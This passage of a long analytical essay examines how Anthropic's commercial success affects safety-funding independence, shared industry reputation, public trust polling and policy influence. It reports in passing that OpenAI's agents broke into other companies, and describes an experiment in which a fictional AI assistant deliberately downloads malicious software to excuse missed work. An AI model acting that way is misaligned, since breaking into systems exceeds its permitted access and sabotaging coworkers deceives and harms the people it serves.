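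Recipients will also have to wait. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can then put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds a donation until the donor recommends a charity. These funds have no minimum annual payout, so the money could stay there for years.

### Relying on one company's shares

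Organisations that depend on these donations would also depend on Anthropic's share price. Suppose an institute receives 60% of its $10 million budget from donors who give a fixed number of Anthropic shares each year. If the price halves, the institute loses $3 million and may have to dismiss almost a third of its staff. A serious accident involving Claude could cause such a fall just when independent researchers had the most work to do.

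Many organisations in effective altruism had a similar disappointment when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after its founder's fraud. They had planned around its grants, and some had to return money they had received. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, told Transformer that organisations should not have to return donations from Anthropic's employees, because the employees earned their shares honestly. But an institute that expands before the donations arrive could run out of money if the shares fall or the donors change their minds.

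Dependence on donations from Anthropic's employees could also make researchers less willing to criticize the company. An institute that publishes a damaging report about Anthropic might upset the employees who fund it and reduce the value of their next gift. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review it. Donors can also influence the field without threatening anyone, by favouring groups that share their views and leaving campaigners for a halt to AI development, such as PauseAI, with little of the money.

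METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This protects its independence but rules out some of the donors most interested in its work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large developers. Three other non-profits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees in March 2026. Transformer, which reported these differences, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which advises donors and could also gain from the surge in donations from developers' employees.

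Donors could reduce the financial risk by selling their shares as soon as the rules allow and putting the proceeds into a diversified endowment whose trustees don't work for an AI company. This would be easy for employees with modest holdings. It would be harder for the Public Benefit Fund, which holds 86% as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record IPO, because selling them quickly could lower the share price for other holders.

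## Public trust in the field

Most people who read about AI developers in the news will never read their safety policies, and many don't know which company makes which chatbot. If they can't tell developers apart, one company's conduct may change their opinion of all of them, so its rivals can gain or lose trust without doing anything.

### How companies come to share a reputation

King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons", much as farmers share a pasture that any of them can ruin. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 study by Barnett and King, explains that this happens when outsiders can't judge a company separately from its competitors, and so credit or blame the whole industry for its conduct. Governments sometimes do the same. American officials could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so they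 made all chemical producers pay towards the clean-up.

Barnett and King point out that one company's success can also help its rivals get resources, by making a new industry seem legitimate. A bank that has used Claude for a year without trouble may be more willing to try Gemini.

A simple formula shows how a shared reputation changes the reward for being careful:

trust in a company = (1 − w) × its own conduct + w × the industry's average conduct

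Here w is how far outsiders lump companies together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose there are five developers, w is 0.8, and one of them improves its conduct by 10 points. The industry average rises by 2 points, so trust in the careful developer rises by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. Trust in each of its four rivals rises by 1.6 points, or 6.4 points in total, even though their conduct hasn't changed. If w were 0.2, the careful developer would gain 8.4 points and each rival 0.4. A race to the top therefore works poorly when the public can't tell developers apart, because most of the gain in trust goes to companies that didn't improve. Likewise, a careless developer bears only part of the loss of trust it causes.

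### How the chemical industry repaired its reputation

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies feared that the public would see all of them as dangerous, and in 1989 their trade association began to introduce a joint programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King tested whether the programme reduced the harm that one company's accident did to the others. Their event study covered 735 companies and 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they measured the effect on other chemical companies' share prices over the next five days.

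Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. Over the whole period, an accident lowered the share price of the company that had it by about 1% on average. The pre-Bhopal estimate is the least reliable because only about 4% of the data come from those years.

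Responsible Care seems to have worked by changing how outsiders interpreted accidents. Companies gave plant tours, told local officials about the risks and helped each other respond to accidents. Accidents at member companies then did less harm to the rest of the industry, and non-members benefited as much as members did. But earlier research had found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the rules.

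The AI industry's joint commitments could have the same effect. If every large developer has a safety policy and has signed the White House accord, an accident at one may look like a rare failure in a sound system, whether or not the system is sound. The accord also resembles the charge on chemical producers. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, the White House asked every signatory that trains frontier models for the same controls. The break-in was probably only one of the reasons for that request.

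### How blame spreads between AIs

Experiments suggest that people generalize from one AI's failure more readily than from one person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, 205 people read a news article about Arkansas wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky, and the second group rated the same for another person. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

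The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, so a typical participant who read about the algorithm was about as pessimistic as someone at the 64th percentile of those who read about the person. The effect was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). It was larger (0.55) in a study that also told its 502 participants how often such calculations usually go wrong.

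The main reason seems to be that people think algorithms are all alike. In the study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as much more alike than people, and this accounted for most of the effect. Knowing more about AI, as measured by a 16-question test, made no difference. But in another study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the algorithms doing this work had little in common, and the effect disappeared. Developers might therefore limit the damage from a rival's failure by explaining how their models differ, though general education about AI may not help.

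Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of mistakes. Their participants read about an assistant at a company with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software so that it would have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7:

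| Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to other assistants whether the wrongdoer was a chatbot or a person, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, in which the assistant had a name and participants rated AIs or humans in general. One AI's wrongdoing raised the rating of all AIs by 1.1 points, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, while one person's wrongdoing hardly changed the rating of humanity. The difference between AIs and humans was fairly small (partial η² = 0.04).

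The phrase "double standard" may also mislead, because even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. One more bad example could hardly lower their already low opinion of humans, but they had less experience of AIs to weigh against the story.

Neither set of experiments tested whether one AI's good conduct improves people's opinion of other AIs. Manoli and colleagues compared wrongdoing with ordinary behaviour, and Longoni and colleagues studied only failures. If people think AIs are all alike, good conduct should have this effect. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which friendly contact with one member of an unfamiliar group often improved people's views of the whole group. But an AI developer's good conduct is often hard to see. A company that blocks a request for help with a weapon has prevented something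 nobody else knew about, and a model that works as it should rarely makes the news. In practice, failures therefore probably affect opinions of other AIs more than good conduct does, even if people would generalize equally from both. An experiment could test whether they do by adding a third version of the story, in which the assistant finds the malicious software and protects its coworkers.

The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single story, and no story named a real developer. Surveys just before and just after OpenAI's break-in would have better tested whether Anthropic and Google lost trust because of it. Pew Research Center's latest survey of how Americans feel about AI ended on June 28, about three weeks before OpenAI revealed the break-in.

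### More users, but not more trust

If the leading developers' success made the public more comfortable with AI, survey responses should have become more favourable as their revenue grew. Three series of American surveys allow a rough check. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) cover views on harm and trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people use ChatGPT.

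| Share of American adults who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| use ChatGPT | 18% | 34% | 44% |

The wording of the first three questions stayed the same. Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026, which may explain part of that year's increase.

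The largest change in concern came before the table begins. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% were by early August 2023. This rise coincided with AI's first great popular success. Concern then hardly changed for three years, while developers' revenue multiplied.

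Gallup's results are less one-sided. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose by 10 points between 2023 and 2025, so growing sales don't always come with falling trust. But the improvement stopped in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI grew faster than ever. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of the increase came from people who had been undecided, but the share expecting more good also fell, from 38% to 34%.

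The timing doesn't prove that commercial success caused the change. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a study for the polling company Morning Consult, links the recent decline to news about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health. But success may have contributed by making people fear for their jobs. Companies pay for AI tools partly because they do work that employees used to do, so the most successful products may also worry people the most. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

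People can use AI without approving of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. They were less negative about its effect on them personally, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, reported by Fortune (2026), 26% rated AI positively and 46% negatively.

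Laughlin's figures suggest why people can use AI without approving of it, so a company that gains customers doesn't necessarily gain supporters. Americans who trusted themselves to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who didn't by 16 percentage points, but those who didn't trust AI companies outnumbered those who did by 14 points. Someone might find ChatGPT useful for writing letters while worrying that other people will use it to spread lies or that an employer will use it to replace staff.

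Adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older people do, have become especially wary of AI. Pew found that 55% of them were more concerned than excited about it in June 2026, up from 42% in 2023. In Gallup's surveys, the share of this age group that trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year. These surveys don't show whether people became more negative after they started using AI, because that would require following the same people over time.

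Elsewhere, use and trust have often risen together. Laughlin reports that net trust in ChatGPT, the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't, rose in the year to April 2026 in most of the countries where Morning Consult tracked the change. It rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil, but fell by 1.4 in the United States. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini gained users quickly and became more trusted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites surveys in 30 countries. In many of them, people became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

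People in all these countries can read about the same successful companies, and many use the same models. The different trends suggest that local politics, news coverage and fears about jobs affect trust more than the developers' success does.

### Does the public notice a careful developer?

Anthropic can't earn much public trust for being careful if most people have no opinion of it. In Laughlin's surveys from March and April 2026, that was true of 73% of Americans. The last column below leaves those people out:

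| Company or product | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 45% |

People who had an opinion trusted Anthropic somewhat more than OpenAI and much more than xAI, but less than Gemini. Anthropic's emphasis on safety may explain its lead over OpenAI and xAI, but Google does not present itself as unusually cautious, and many people probably trust Gemini because they have used Google's other products for years. The people who know Anthropic may also be mostly well-paid professionals who use Claude at work, and such groups trust AI companies more in general.

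Anthropic leads in revenue but remains fairly obscure because it sells mainly to businesses. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of Americans used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% had heard of Claude and 90% had heard of ChatGPT. Recognizing a name isn't enough to compare companies' safety records. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked people in spring 2026 whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

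Another survey found that opinion of Anthropic was clearly less divided by party than opinion of its rivals. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible American companies. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Other companies linked to AI, including Nvidia and Meta, moved in the same direction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Anthropic, which the poll included for the first time, had a gap of only 1 point.

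The ratings in The Harris Poll (2026) may not show whether Anthropic's caution appeals equally to both parties. They were collected between February 13 and March 3, when Anthropic was in a public dispute with a Republican administration over military use of its models. Democrats may have liked the company more because of the dispute, and Republicans less. Only people familiar with a company rated it, and each company received about 325 ratings, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

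The public also worries more about misinformation and job losses than about the dangers Anthropic emphasizes. In Laughlin's survey, 39% of Americans agreed that AI companies' products had spread misinformation and 38% that the products threatened jobs, but only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilization. A developer could have the best safeguards against biological weapons and still disappoint someone who mainly fears losing a job. Only 13% of respondents thought AI companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do.

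### Influence over policy

Success gives a developer access to officials that most critics lack. In January 2026, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reported that a member of Congress was organizing meetings between the heads of AI companies and his younger colleagues. The six leaders who signed the White House accord that September all ran or represented large companies, and no independent safety organisation signed. Money also helps developers gain access. Google and Meta put $10 million into a new political group to support candidates for California's legislature.

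But access doesn't guarantee influence. Anthropic's rising revenue did not stop the Defense Department from labelling it a supply chain risk. Officials also have to consider voters, who don't have much trust in either AI companies or the government. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. A deal between a leading developer and the White House may therefore do little to make the industry more acceptable to the public.

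Laughlin found that Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from more than 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. A developer whose access depends on Republican goodwill could lose influence if Democrats win power in an election. Anthropic's similar standing with both parties may help it in that case, if the Harris result is reliable.

A leader's warnings about AI can also seem self-interested. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that an honest developer would issue warnings for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the official trusts the developer to be honest, a warning should raise the estimate to 63%. But if the official thinks there is an even chance that the developer issues warnings for 80% of its models whether or not they are dangerous, perhaps because warnings make its products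 sound powerful, the estimate should rise only to 41%. A warning is weaker evidence of danger the more the company seems to gain from issuing it. The company can regain some credibility by doing something costly, such as delaying a product.

Transformer made a related criticism of an essay Amodei published in January. Amodei wrote that very powerful AI might be one or two years away and could lead to catastrophe, but the first step he proposed was a law requiring companies to be more open about their work. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass such a law, so stricter rules might arrive too late. Transformer argued that the gap between his alarming predictions and his modest proposals made it easy to dismiss him as another executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor".

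Amodei's stricter proposals in November partly answer this criticism, but they also invite the suspicion that the leading developer wants rules to protect its position. A successful developer can therefore look insincere for requesting weak rules or self-serving for requesting strong ones. Someone with less to gain, such as a university researcher or an employee who has resigned, might persuade an official more easily but struggle more to get a meeting.

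### Anthropic's split with former allies

Independent safety researchers could once vouch for Anthropic's good intentions. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the safety community, and that the company counted these researchers among its closest allies for most of its history. In the months before the stock market listing, some prominent members of the community openly broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

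That judgement is compatible with Anthropic having the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Someone who believes that no company yet knows how to control superintelligence may see the developer likely to build it first as the most dangerous, even if it is more careful than its rivals. On this view, Anthropic became more of a threat as it moved ahead, even where its safety practices hadn't got worse.

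On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Coxon was among the speakers. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic replied that it had sought to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision.

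The extent of the split is unclear. Adler described only his own acquaintances, and a protest of 100 people is small. Many safety researchers still work at Anthropic, and some outside critics, such as Mowshowitz, raise strong objections but also praise particular decisions. Anthropic's success is also only one possible cause of the split. The company had dropped its promise to pause in February, and the leak of its draft bill in October angered some of the same people. Anthropic might have lost allies over these decisions even as a small company, though the decisions would have mattered less to anyone who didn't expect it to build the most powerful models.

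The split probably has little direct effect on public opinion, because most Americans know too little about Anthropic to have noticed it. It could matter more to officials and potential recruits. A lawmaker who wants to know whether Anthropic's proposals would make AI safer may ask independent researchers, and will now hear more disagreement. But the researchers may gain credibility, because it is harder to dismiss their warnings as marketing for Anthropic when they are protesting outside its offices.
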